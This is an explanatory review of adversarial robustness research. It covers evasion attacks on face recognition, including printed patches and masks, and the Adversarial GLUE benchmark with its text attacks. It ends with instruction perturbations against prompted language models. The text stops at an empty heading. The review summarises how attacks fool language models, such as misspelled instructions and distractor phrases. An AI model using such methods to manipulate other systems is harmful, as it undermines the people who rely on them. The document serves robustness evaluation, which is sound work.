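Knowing a system's architecture helped attackers more than knowing its training data in 19 of the 20 combinations of system and attack. The gap was largest for sticker attacks on FaceNet, which succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew the training data. The exception was PGD on the 50-layer ArcFace, which succeeded 81% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 90% when the attacker knew the training data.

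The experiment probably exaggerates this gap. Attackers without the training data lost little, because they still had other photographs of the same 100 people. Tong and colleagues also started each closed-set model from a published model with the same architecture, so a surrogate with the right architecture probably shared the target's starting parameters, which is a much bigger advantage than knowing the architecture alone.

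A second experiment used *open-set* systems, the usual kind, which compare embeddings. PGD images prepared on a FaceNet with different training data fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time. The rate was only around 50% between ArcFace models with the same training data but different depths. This supports the finding for PGD. The results for wearable changes were less clear. Stickers mostly failed whether the attacker knew the architecture or the training data, and masks worked about equally well in both cases.

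Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. In their tests on VGGFace and FaceNet with attackers who had no knowledge of the system, this was true for attacks using glasses, stickers and masks. PGD attacks, however, succeeded less often on the open-set versions than on the closed-set ones (26% against 40% for VGGFace, and 55% against 83% for FaceNet).

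Impersonation with a worn object was much harder. When the attacker had no knowledge of the system, glasses frames, stickers and masks made closed-set models identify the wearer as the chosen victim at most 2% of the time. Most such attacks on open-set systems succeeded less than 10% of the time.

An attacker with full knowledge could also design one pattern that works for many people. A mask design shared by 20 people hid 56% to 91% of them from the closed-set systems, but shared stickers hid nobody from the three ArcFace models. Mass-produced masks are therefore a more plausible threat than mass-produced stickers.

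All the glasses, stickers and masks were drawn digitally on existing photographs. Tong and colleagues reason that a real object gives the attacker less freedom, so robustness to the drawn version is a lower bound on robustness to the real one. If so, attack success rates would probably be lower for a printed mask in front of a camera than those in the table.

### A different face detector can spoil the attack

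Croft and colleagues tested attacks prepared for one way of cropping or resizing an image against systems that use another. They altered 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks, including MIM, and used seven face detectors and four resizing methods. The attacker and the system used the same ArcFace recognition model, so only the image preparation differed.

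When both sides used the same detector, almost every attack succeeded. The table shows success rates for LowKey, one of the three attacks, with some of the detectors.

| Attacker's detector | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 98% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 47% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 51% |

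The 78-point drop that Croft and colleagues report in their summary is the worst case and isn't typical. LowKey still succeeded 78% of the time on average across all 42 mismatched pairs of detectors.

Part of the variation comes from the threshold, the similarity above which a system counts two photographs as a match. Croft and colleagues set it separately for each system, at the point where the system wrongly accepts 5% of strangers. LowKey images prepared with Centerface had an average similarity of 0.36 to other photographs of the same person when the system used OpenCV, and 0.41 when it used Dlib. The attack was therefore slightly weaker against the Dlib system, yet it succeeded 80% of the time there and only 22% of the time with OpenCV. The Dlib system must have had a much higher threshold. Croft and colleagues don't report how often each system fails on unaltered photographs, so some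 of the 80% may be ordinary errors.

It hardly mattered whether the attacker and the system used the same resizing method. LowKey reduced the similarity between the altered photograph and its original to between −0.45 and −0.59 in all 16 combinations of methods. MIM failed when the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing, the crudest method, but a mismatch was not the cause, because MIM failed even when the system used the same method.

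An attack can also unintentionally shift the box that the detector draws around the face. In the main experiment, Croft and colleagues kept the crop from the original photograph. When they ran the same detector again on the altered photograph, the box moved slightly, with an average overlap of about 93%. This raised LowKey's similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, weakening the attack. A real system detects the face in the photograph it receives, so even the 100% figures in the table may be somewhat too high for attacks on deployed systems.

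An attacker can prepare for this uncertainty. When Croft and colleagues changed the attacks to work across several randomly chosen detectors and resizing methods at once, LowKey's success against the OpenCV system rose from 66% to 90%. The attacker drew these detectors from a software library that also contained the system's own, so the gain could be smaller against a company's private detector. The study also did not vary alignment or test an unknown detector together with an unknown recognition model, the combination an outsider normally faces.

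### Ten people with a printed patch

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested a printed patch on ten people. Each participant wore the grey patterned patch on the forehead and walked towards a camera, moving their head by up to 15 degrees. The researchers recorded 60-second videos indoors and outdoors, then compared each frame with a gallery containing celebrity faces and ten photographs of each participant. The table gives the share of frames in which the system misidentified the wearer.

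| Gallery and lighting | ArcFace (source model) | FaceNet (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

They had designed the patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores, so FaceNet's higher rates are surprising. The likely reason is that FaceNet performs poorly when the forehead is covered. In a digital test on LFW pairs, FaceNet failed to recognise a person wearing a plain grey rectangle 15.9% of the time, and ArcFace 2.3%. With a piece of someone else's forehead, the rates were 68.2% and 5.7%, and with the designed patch they were 86.4% and 80.7%. Most of the effect on FaceNet therefore doesn't require an adversarial pattern, while the effect on ArcFace does.

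For the physical test, Kaznacheev and colleagues don't report how often the two models misidentified participants with a bare forehead or a plain patch, so it is unknown how much of the 92% the pattern caused. The digital success rates can't supply this baseline because they count pairs that fall below a verification threshold, whereas the video test uses the best match in a gallery.

Measuring success per frame may also overstate how useful the patch is to someone avoiding surveillance. ArcFace still identified the wearer in more than a third of the indoor frames, and a camera usually records many frames. If ten frames were independent, ArcFace would misidentify the wearer in all ten only about 1% of the time, and FaceNet about 43%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figures would be higher, but an operator who checks several frames still has a much better chance of identifying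 the wearer than the per-frame rates in the table.

Ten people are too few to show how the patch works on different faces. Kaznacheev and colleagues also describe the physical test as indoor in their limitations, although their results include outdoor videos. They acknowledge that a guard would probably notice the patch. The test is still good evidence that a printed pattern can work on camera, at changing distances and in daylight. It measured only dodging, so it doesn't show that anyone could use the patch to unlock another person's account.

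### Snow, noise and blur

A deployed system also has to handle poor photographs that nobody has altered on purpose. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 20 kinds of image damage, such as fog, blur, noise and blocked areas, and 10 changes of appearance, such as age, expression and make-up, each at five strengths. It evaluates 19 published models and three commercial services on altered versions of LFW, CFP-FP and YTF.

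On the damaged LFW pairs, the published models' average accuracy ranged from 84.6% (SphereFace) to 95.2% (AdaFace). Noise lowered accuracy the most. Kang and colleagues describe faults in the camera sensor as nearly harmless. That is true of colour shifts, but poor focus cut AdaFace's accuracy from 99.83% to 87.34%.

The benchmark also includes TransFace, a transformer trained for face recognition. It averaged 94.6% on the damaged pairs, close to the scores of the convolutional networks AdaFace and ArcFace. This result is more direct evidence about face recognition transformers than results from general image classifiers, but it measures robustness to image damage, not to attacks.

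Resistance to random image damage is a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. ArcFace still judged an average of 93.2% of pairs correctly across five strengths of Gaussian noise, but RobFR's attacks fooled it with changes too small to see. Defences against attacks don't solve the problem of damage either. Kang and colleagues tested ten defended models, some adversarially trained, and found limited improvement on damaged images.

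The commercial services did worse than the published models because they often found no face in the photograph. The last column below counts each of these rejections as an error.

| Service | Accuracy, undamaged | Rejected, damaged | Accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 99.65% | 35.31% | 64.27% |
| iFLYTEK | 97.99% | 25.68% | 69.72% |
| Tencent | 99.75% | 19.94% | 78.61% |

Aliyun rejected every photograph with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. On the other 19 kinds of damage, it was about 99% accurate on the pairs it accepted, so its recognition model may be as good as any of the published ones. The published models had an easier task because Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces before damaging the images. A benchmark that starts from aligned faces can't measure detector failures, which were the main weakness of all three services.

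The changes in appearance lowered scores less, and the editing software may have caused some of that loss. Kang and colleagues used one generative tool to change age, expression and head position. AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on all eight of these edits, whether the tool aged the face by years or only opened the eyes. It scored 99.3% and 99.7% on added accessories and make-up, which came from other tools. A loss of about three points on all eight edits suggests that the tool itself slightly changes the person's identity, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is the hardest change is weakly supported. Wu and colleagues' later *Goldilocks* test sets avoid this problem because they use unedited photographs.

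### What NIST tests

NIST runs the best-known independent tests of commercial face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers can't see. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page updated in April 2025, lists continuing tests for comparing two faces, searching a gallery, detecting morphs, judging image quality and estimating age. None of these tests includes a search for pixel changes that fool the submitted software.

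The closest test is the one for morphs, which are also made to cause false matches. NIST's *FATE MORPH* results, last updated in January 2026, show how many morphs each detector misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine photographs. They also show how often ordinary recognition software matches a morph to both people whose faces it blends. NIST adds that developers didn't necessarily design that software to handle morphs.

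NIST has also tested how well algorithms detect physical attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts of nine types. The best algorithms caught every printed photograph or screen when its edges and the attacker's hands were visible, while flagging 1% of genuine images. On a closer crop without those clues, the best one missed 0.5%. For one type of attack that NIST didn't name, the best algorithm missed 13% when detecting impersonation and 62% when detecting dodging.

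These figures cover detection only, so a missed attack might still have failed to fool the recognition model. Ngan and colleagues left out *injection attacks*, which feed a digital image into the system without using the camera. The pixel attacks in RobFR and the 2025 challenge would normally reach a system this way or as an uploaded file. The test also used stored images, without live cameras, special sensors or instructions such as "turn your head". A good result is therefore weak evidence of security against altered files. A phone with a depth sensor may also be more secure than a poor result suggests.

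NIST doesn't claim to test complete installations. When NIST (2021) published a study of face recognition for air travel, it called cameras "an influential variable" that the study did not focus on, and advised airlines and immigration authorities to run their own tests on site. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes such a test at Brisbane airport in late 2025 and early 2026. The test compared kiosk photographs with passport images, and searched a gallery of 7,712 images for faces photographed at the bag drop. An operator could test the whole process, from camera to match threshold, by adding printed patches and altered files to a trial like this.

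### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires some face recognition systems to resist adversarial examples. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their use. Where appropriate, their security measures must deal with inputs designed to make the model fail and with poisoned training data. The law sets no perturbation budget, minimum score or required test, so for now a supplier has to justify its own choice of test. The law also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

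The high-risk list includes *remote biometric identification*, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person. Its biometric part excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. Most scores from RobFR, RobFace and the 2025 challenge come from one-to-one checks of this kind. A supplier of a crowd-search system would need tests that search a large gallery, such as RobFR's MegaFace test and the video test by Kaznacheev and colleagues.

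Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to biometric systems on the list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers can find the date that now applies to them in the consolidated text of the law.

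## How does Adversarial GLUE test language models?

Boxin Wang, Chejian Xu and colleagues released *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE) in 2021 as a fixed set of 4,978 test examples. As with the altered faces in TALFW and RobFace, anyone can test a model on it without carrying out an attack.

AdvGLUE uses two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as surrogates for preparing attacks. BERT dates from 2018, and RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained version from 2019. Both learn from large amounts of ordinary text and then need *fine-tuning*, which is further training on labelled examples of one task.

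### Five tasks and 14 attack methods

AdvGLUE covers five of the nine GLUE tasks.

| Task | What the model decides | Possible answers | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 2 | 422 |
| MNLI | Whether a second text follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 1,864 |
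| RTE | Whether a second text follows from the first | 2 | 304 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 2 | 968 |

The designers left out tasks that had too little data or no well-defined automatic attack, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Five *word-level* methods produced 2,546 of the test examples. TextBugger misspells important words. TextFooler replaces them with words that have similar embeddings, which usually means they appear in similar contexts. BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the rest of the sentence, and SememePSO takes replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings. CompAttack combines these approaches. In a positive film review, it changed "bubble" to "bybble" in the phrase "seems to bubble up", and the surrogates labelled the review negative.

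Five *sentence-level* methods produced another 1,685 examples. SCPN and T3 use a sentence's grammatical structure to rewrite it, and AdvFever applies 23 fixed rewriting rules. The other two methods add distracting text. In one MNLI example, the first text quotes Severn telling people they are not welcome, and the second reports that Severn said so. The designers added "and true is true" to the end of the second text. The second text still follows from the first, but the surrogate models classified it as a contradiction.

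The remaining 747 examples are *human-written*, or come from templates that people wrote. In one, a reviewer calls a film perfect, then adds "but I used to think it was annoying". The review is positive because the reviewer's present opinion counts, but the surrogate models labelled it negative.

### The older tests inside AdvGLUE

The human-written examples come from four earlier projects, two of which also supplied the distractions.

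AdvSQuAD is the oldest of these datasets. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They changed the names and key words in each question, invented an answer, and combined the two into a statement to add to the paragraph. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed statements that contradicted the true answer. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model answered "Jeff Dean" instead of John Elway after Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

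Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's average fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because Jia and Liang used the worst score from up to five versions of each question. With one randomly chosen version, people scored 89.2. AdvGLUE includes 57 of the distracting sentences in its QNLI task. The model sees only the question and the distracting sentence, and should say that the sentence doesn't answer the question.

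*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) built StressTest after examining 100 errors from each half of the MNLI development data, all made by one of the best models of the time. Many errors followed simple cues: the model tended to predict "follows" when two texts shared many words and "contradicts" when it saw "not". Adding "and true is true", which changes the word overlap, cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 47.2%, and adding "and false is not true" cut it to 39.5%. Naik and colleagues also generated questions about numbers, such as whether someone with 350 pounds of cement has less than 750 pounds. AdvGLUE uses the added phrases as distractions and the number questions as human-written examples.

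To build ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to fool a model, as described in *Adversarial NLI*. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradicts", and wrote a sentence to match. If the model chose the wrong label, other people checked the writer's label. The first round used BERT, and the second and third used RoBERTa models that had also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages.

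*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, which generates many short tests of one skill from a template. AdvGLUE uses CheckList's tests of negation and the order of events. In a test of changed opinions, BERT failed on 18.8% of the sentences and RoBERTa on 11.0%. AdvGLUE also uses CheckList's random web addresses and user names as distractions.

The human-written examples are new inputs, not altered GLUE inputs. Writers composed the ANLI sentences from scratch, and the number questions come from algebra problems. A model may fail the number questions because it is bad at arithmetic, even if edits to a sentence it understands could not fool it. The difference between a model's GLUE and AdvGLUE scores therefore reflects both altered inputs and harder questions.

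### From an attack to a test example

The automatic attacks start from GLUE's development sets, which are public examples with known answers. Boxin Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples for each of the larger tasks and used all the examples for the smaller ones. They then put the altered texts through several checks:

1. They attacked three surrogates (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) and kept an altered text only if it fooled all three.
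2. For word-level attacks, they dropped any text with more than 15% of its words changed, so a 20-word sentence could have at most three changes. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts that an automatic measure, BERTScore, rated as most similar to the originals.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. It stayed only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one.

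The workers first had to label at least 17 of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, between 33 and 70 qualified.

*Adversarial GLUE* reports a human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished examples, depending on the task. The designers calculated this by comparing the answer of one worker, chosen at random from five, with the majority answer of the same five, so it is not an independent measure of how well people do. Because at least four of the five had to agree, the expected accuracy can't be below 80%.

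The designers skipped this check for the distractions and human-written examples because they considered these valid already. Together they make up 1,760 of the 4,978 examples, or 35%. Skipping the check is reasonable for most of them, since adding "and true is true" doesn't change whether one sentence follows from another, and people had already checked the ANLI labels. But in a sample of 100 StressTest number questions, at least two of three annotators confirmed only 91% of the labels, so some wrong labels may remain.

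At least one doubtful example also passed the full check. One original question asks whether someone can learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26, and the other asks about age 24, so the correct label is "not equivalent". SCPN rewrote the question about age 26 as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now seem to ask the same thing, but the benchmark still counts "equivalent" as a mistake.

The designers published about 10% of the examples for development and kept the rest hidden as a test set, so that developers couldn't train on them. They released the test set in January 2024, according to the AdvGLUE website. A newer model may therefore score high partly because it was trained on the test set.

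### Why nine out of ten successful attacks disappear

Boxin Wang and colleagues measured each attack before and after these checks. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. The paper's printed formula for the attack success rate instead adds up a separate fraction for every input, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model was wrong before the attack. The *curated* success rate is also a share of the correctly classified inputs, but it counts only errors on altered texts that passed every check.

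On film reviews, TextFooler's average success rate against the three surrogates was 95.38%. After curation it was 8.97%. The *filter rate*, the share of successes that the checks removed, is

$$
1-\frac{8.97}{95.38}\approx 0.906
$$

or 90.6%. TextBugger has almost the same filter rate, but the reasons differ.

| What happened to a successful attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool all three surrogates | 63.56% | 64.87% |
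| Changed more than 15% of the words | 11.06% | 22.40% |
| Fewer than four of five workers agreed | 10.56% | 2.27% |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 5.43% | 0.51% |
| Kept | 9.38% | 9.96% |

The table doesn't support the high figure in the paper's summary, which says that around 90% of the attacks' examples either change the meaning or mislead people. Workers rejected 16% of TextFooler's successes, while automatic checks removed almost 75% before any worker saw them. Those checks may remove edits that preserve the meaning, such as one that fools BERT but not RoBERTa.

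Workers rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts that reached them but only 22% of the TextBugger texts. TextBugger misspells words, which readers can usually still recognise, while TextFooler substitutes near-synonyms, which may change the meaning. The filter rate does not show this difference, so it is a poor measure of how often an attack produces a fair test.

The 63% may not apply to all of TextFooler's successes either. If an edit really turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent model should change its answer, so the text will easily pass the first check, which keeps only texts that fool all three surrogates. That check may therefore increase the share of invalid texts, though the limit on changed words probably reduces it.

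Some of the rejected texts may have been fair tests. On unaltered reviews, a qualified worker chose the right label 89.2% of the time. If workers made errors independently, about 9% of unaltered reviews would fail the four-out-of-five rule. For MNLI, where individual accuracy was 80.4%, about a quarter of unaltered examples would fail.

### Text attacks that change the right answer

An altered text is *valid* if it has the same correct answer as the original text. Invalid texts are a common problem in research on text attacks. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of such attacks, includes a negative review that became positive when an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

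Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text. The average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), below the 4 that the researchers considered necessary. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers used human judgments to set stricter limits on similarity and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

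A larger study found less fault with TextFooler. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Overall, the participants' label differed from the original for 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

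| Texts | Labelled as in the original |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% |
| PSO, the search method in SememePSO | 63.5% |
| BAE and CLARE, which also use language models to choose words | 55.4% each |

TextFooler's result is not significantly different from that for unaltered text, while for BAE and CLARE people did little better than guessing.

Studies disagree about TextFooler partly because they asked people different questions. A review can change its meaning and still be positive, so fewer texts pass a test of meaning than a test of the label. But the AdvGLUE workers also judged labels, and they rejected most of TextFooler's reviews. The four-out-of-five rule alone can't explain this, because it would reject only about 15% of texts if each person labelled 85.9% correctly and made errors independently. The remaining difference may come from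 the check that a text fools all three surrogates, or from text length, since Dyrmishi and colleagues included IMDB and Yelp reviews, in which one wrong word often matters less than in a single sentence from SST-2.

Invalid texts can make a model look much less robust than it is if a study skips human checking. With images, an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy because each failure it finds is real. With text, some failures may not be real because an edit can change the right answer. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 720 of them. Its robust accuracy appears to be at most 18%. If a quarter of the 720 edits changed the right answer, only 540 failures are real, and the bound rises to 36%.

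Success rates can also lead to the wrong choice of attack if nobody checks whether the altered texts are valid. TextFooler appeared stronger than an older method, GeneticAttack, but it allowed replacement words that were less similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both, GeneticAttack's search was more successful. They also found that training a model on TextFooler's texts lowered the model's accuracy, but training on texts from their stricter version of TextFooler didn't. Invalid texts that keep their old labels may teach a model wrong answers.

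Newer work has the same problem. *AtomEval* (2026) re-examined attacks on models that check factual claims and found that, in most cases, the usual success rate was well above the rate counting only valid attacks. Many rewritten claims fooled the checker only because they stated something different. Human checks also remain small. For *LBA* (2026), a new attack that needs few queries, ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts for each method and dataset, alongside an evaluation by GPT-4o.

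A valid text can still look suspicious. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. AdvGLUE's checks don't remove such texts, so the benchmark measures whether a model correctly handles altered wording that people still understand, not whether an attacker could get that wording past a human moderator.

### The results from 2021

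Boxin Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six ordinary models and four versions with robust training, which is meant to make a model less sensitive to small changes. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The GLUE scores come from the development sets, which the designers also used to make the altered texts.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
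| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |

ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score and the second-lowest AdvGLUE score among the ordinary models. Most of the drop came from RTE and MNLI. It scored 23.0% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%, and between 14.6% and 20.2% on the two halves of MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores this far below guessing suggest one systematic mistake. On the other three tasks ELECTRA averaged 56.0, almost the same as DeBERTa's 56.6 and above RoBERTa's 53.5, so the average over all five tasks doesn't show how narrow the weakness is.

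Robust training brought little or no benefit. SMART raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. FreeLB's gain of 0.26 points is well within chance variation, and InfoBERT lowered the score by more than four points. SMART's gain for RoBERTa came entirely from RTE, where the score rose from 45.4% to 70.4%, while the average over the other four tasks fell by almost two points. RTE has only 304 test examples but counts as much towards the average as MNLI, which has 1,864.

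The next table shows accuracy by type of change.

| Type of change | Examples | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (TextBugger) | 933 | 32.0% | 57.2% | 74.9% |
| Similar embeddings (TextFooler) | 431 | 42.0% | 56.5% | 65.1% |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-ATTACK) | 324 | 45.2% | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| Words from HowNet (SememePSO) | 496 | 45.9% | 49.8% | 65.3% |
| Combined word changes (CompAttack) | 362 | 33.9% | 55.9% | 62.5% |
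| Rewritten sentence structure | 672 | 44.9% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| Added distractions | 1,013 | 24.2% | 41.9% | 47.2% |
| CheckList | 303 | 16.3% | 37.8% | 45.1% |
| StressTest numbers | 194 | 23.2% | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 10.5% | 35.1% | 54.4% |

Distractions fooled all three models more often than rewritten sentences did. Misspellings were the most damaging word-level change for BERT but the least damaging for DeBERTa, so the most effective attack depends on the model.

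Scores were lowest overall on the human-written tests, but the rows are not directly comparable. ANLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. Every AdvSQuAD example has the same correct answer, "not answered", so a model that always gave it would score 100%. AdvSQuAD also has only 57 examples, which makes its row imprecise.

The top score on the leaderboard rose to 65.45 in July 2022, and the website lists no later entry. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that the same team built AdvGLUE++ for larger models such as GPT-4.

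### Examples chosen because they fool BERT and RoBERTa

Adversarial GLUE includes an automatically altered text only if it fooled both BERT and RoBERTa. BERT scored below random guessing on all five tasks, but because of this selection, its error rate of about two-thirds doesn't measure how often attacks fool it. A model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own errors, even if attacks fooled it just once in ten attempts.

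BERT scored 0.0% on the test set from the first round of ANLI because Nie and colleagues had included only examples that this same BERT model got wrong. BERT's score on AdvGLUE is above zero partly because the designers fine-tuned a new copy with different random seeds, and this copy makes slightly different errors from the surrogate BERT. The score of 33.68 therefore depends on how similar the two copies are as well as on how robust BERT is.

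Selecting examples that a surrogate model gets wrong also affects comparisons between models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a model can do well on such a benchmark by making different errors from the surrogate, even if it makes just as many. The benchmark doesn't detect those errors because it leaves out the examples the surrogate got right.

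Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 models. Without altering any texts, they used one model's internal representations to find and remove the easy examples in a dataset, then tested all the models on the rest. No model rose in the ranking when the same pretrained model had been used for the filtering, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. On MNLI, every model scored 45% or lower after filtering with the strongest model, and the ranking changed greatly with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, a problem that AdvGLUE's four-out-of-five rule reduces.

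Boxin Wang and colleagues respond that their examples expose weaknesses that many models share. Their main evidence is that ELECTRA, which was not used to select the examples, scored lower than RoBERTa on average. But ELECTRA scored lower only on MNLI and RTE and higher on the other three tasks, so this evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The low scores of T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa are better evidence, because these models were not used to select the examples either and each lost more than 30 points. Part of that loss, however, comes from the harder human-written questions.

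DeBERTa's lead of almost 11 points over RoBERTa probably overstates the difference in robustness, because the designers selected examples that fooled RoBERTa. SMART's gain of 3.5 points is probably overstated for a similar reason. Robust training makes a RoBERTa model differ more from the one used to select the examples, so it may avoid some of that model's errors while making new ones that AdvGLUE can't detect. Comparisons among DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5 are fairer, but DeBERTa and ALBERT are only 1.6 points apart, which is close to the variation expected by chance.

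Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions in which people try to find valid examples that fool each of several systems, and the organisers compare how hard each system is to fool. Every system would then face attacks designed for it. AdvGLUE avoids repeating the attacks and human checks for each new model, but its scores don't measure how often a new attack on that model would succeed.

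## What do robustness tests show about current language models?

AdvGLUE attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which needed fine-tuning for each task. People now mostly use language models by *prompting* them. They write an instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive or negative", add the review and read the reply.

With a prompted model, an attacker can alter the instruction as well as the example. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) starts from an instruction that begins "Evaluate the sentiment". One attack misspells the first word as "Evaluane", and another changes the phrase to "Estimating the emotion". The same instruction accompanies every review in the test, so altering it can affect all the answers rather than just one.

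The tester also has to turn a prompted model's free text into a label. A fine-tuned classifier always picks one of the permitted labels, but a prompted model may write a paragraph, refuse or reply "mixed". Testers usually count a reply as wrong if they can't match it to a label, so a low score can come from poor formatting as well as poor understanding.

### Altered examples and altered instructions

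AdvGLUE++, a newer version of AdvGLUE for prompted models, is part of DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark for the trustworthiness of language models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes how AdvGLUE++'s designers ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, on the chat models Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. When asked whether a film review is positive or negative, such a model assigns a probability to each answer. The attacks use these probabilities to find word changes that push the model towards the wrong label.

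Papers score AdvGLUE++ in two ways. Deniz and colleagues report the share of altered examples that a model gets right. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) instead reports how far accuracy drops from the original GLUE examples $x_i$ to the altered ones $x_i'$:

$$
\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[f(x_i')=y_i]\Big)
$$

The two scores can rank models differently. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 65% on altered examples loses 30 points, while one that falls from 60% to 50% loses only 10. The second model looks more robust when measured by the drop, but it gets fewer altered examples right.

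PromptBench, also from 2023, alters the instruction and leaves the examples alone. Its score, the *performance drop rate*, is the share of a model's accuracy that the altered instruction removes:

$$
\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}
$$

Falls from 90% to 72% and from 50% to 40% both give a rate of 0.2. In the original PromptBench tests, edits to characters and words reduced performance the most, so Agrawal and colleagues used these two kinds in their 2025 study.

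One study tested two open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and the much smaller Flan-T5 Large, on about 8,300 examples from three GLUE tasks. For each task, two attacks searched for the edits to six PromptBench instructions that lowered accuracy most, without changing the label names. TextFooler, which replaces words, removed 17.4% of the models' accuracy on average, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them, removed 7.7%. Across both attacks, Llama 3 lost an average of 19.2% of its accuracy and Flan-T5 lost 5.9%.

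Some of this loss may reflect a change in the task rather than error. Accuracy fell further when the altered instruction was less similar in meaning to the original, and a model told to estimate the emotion of a text is doing a slightly different task. Misspellings are easier to defend against. When Agrawal and colleagues asked the model to correct the instruction before using it, the loss from misspellings shrank from 7.7% to 1.6%.

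### Scores for models from 2025 and 2026

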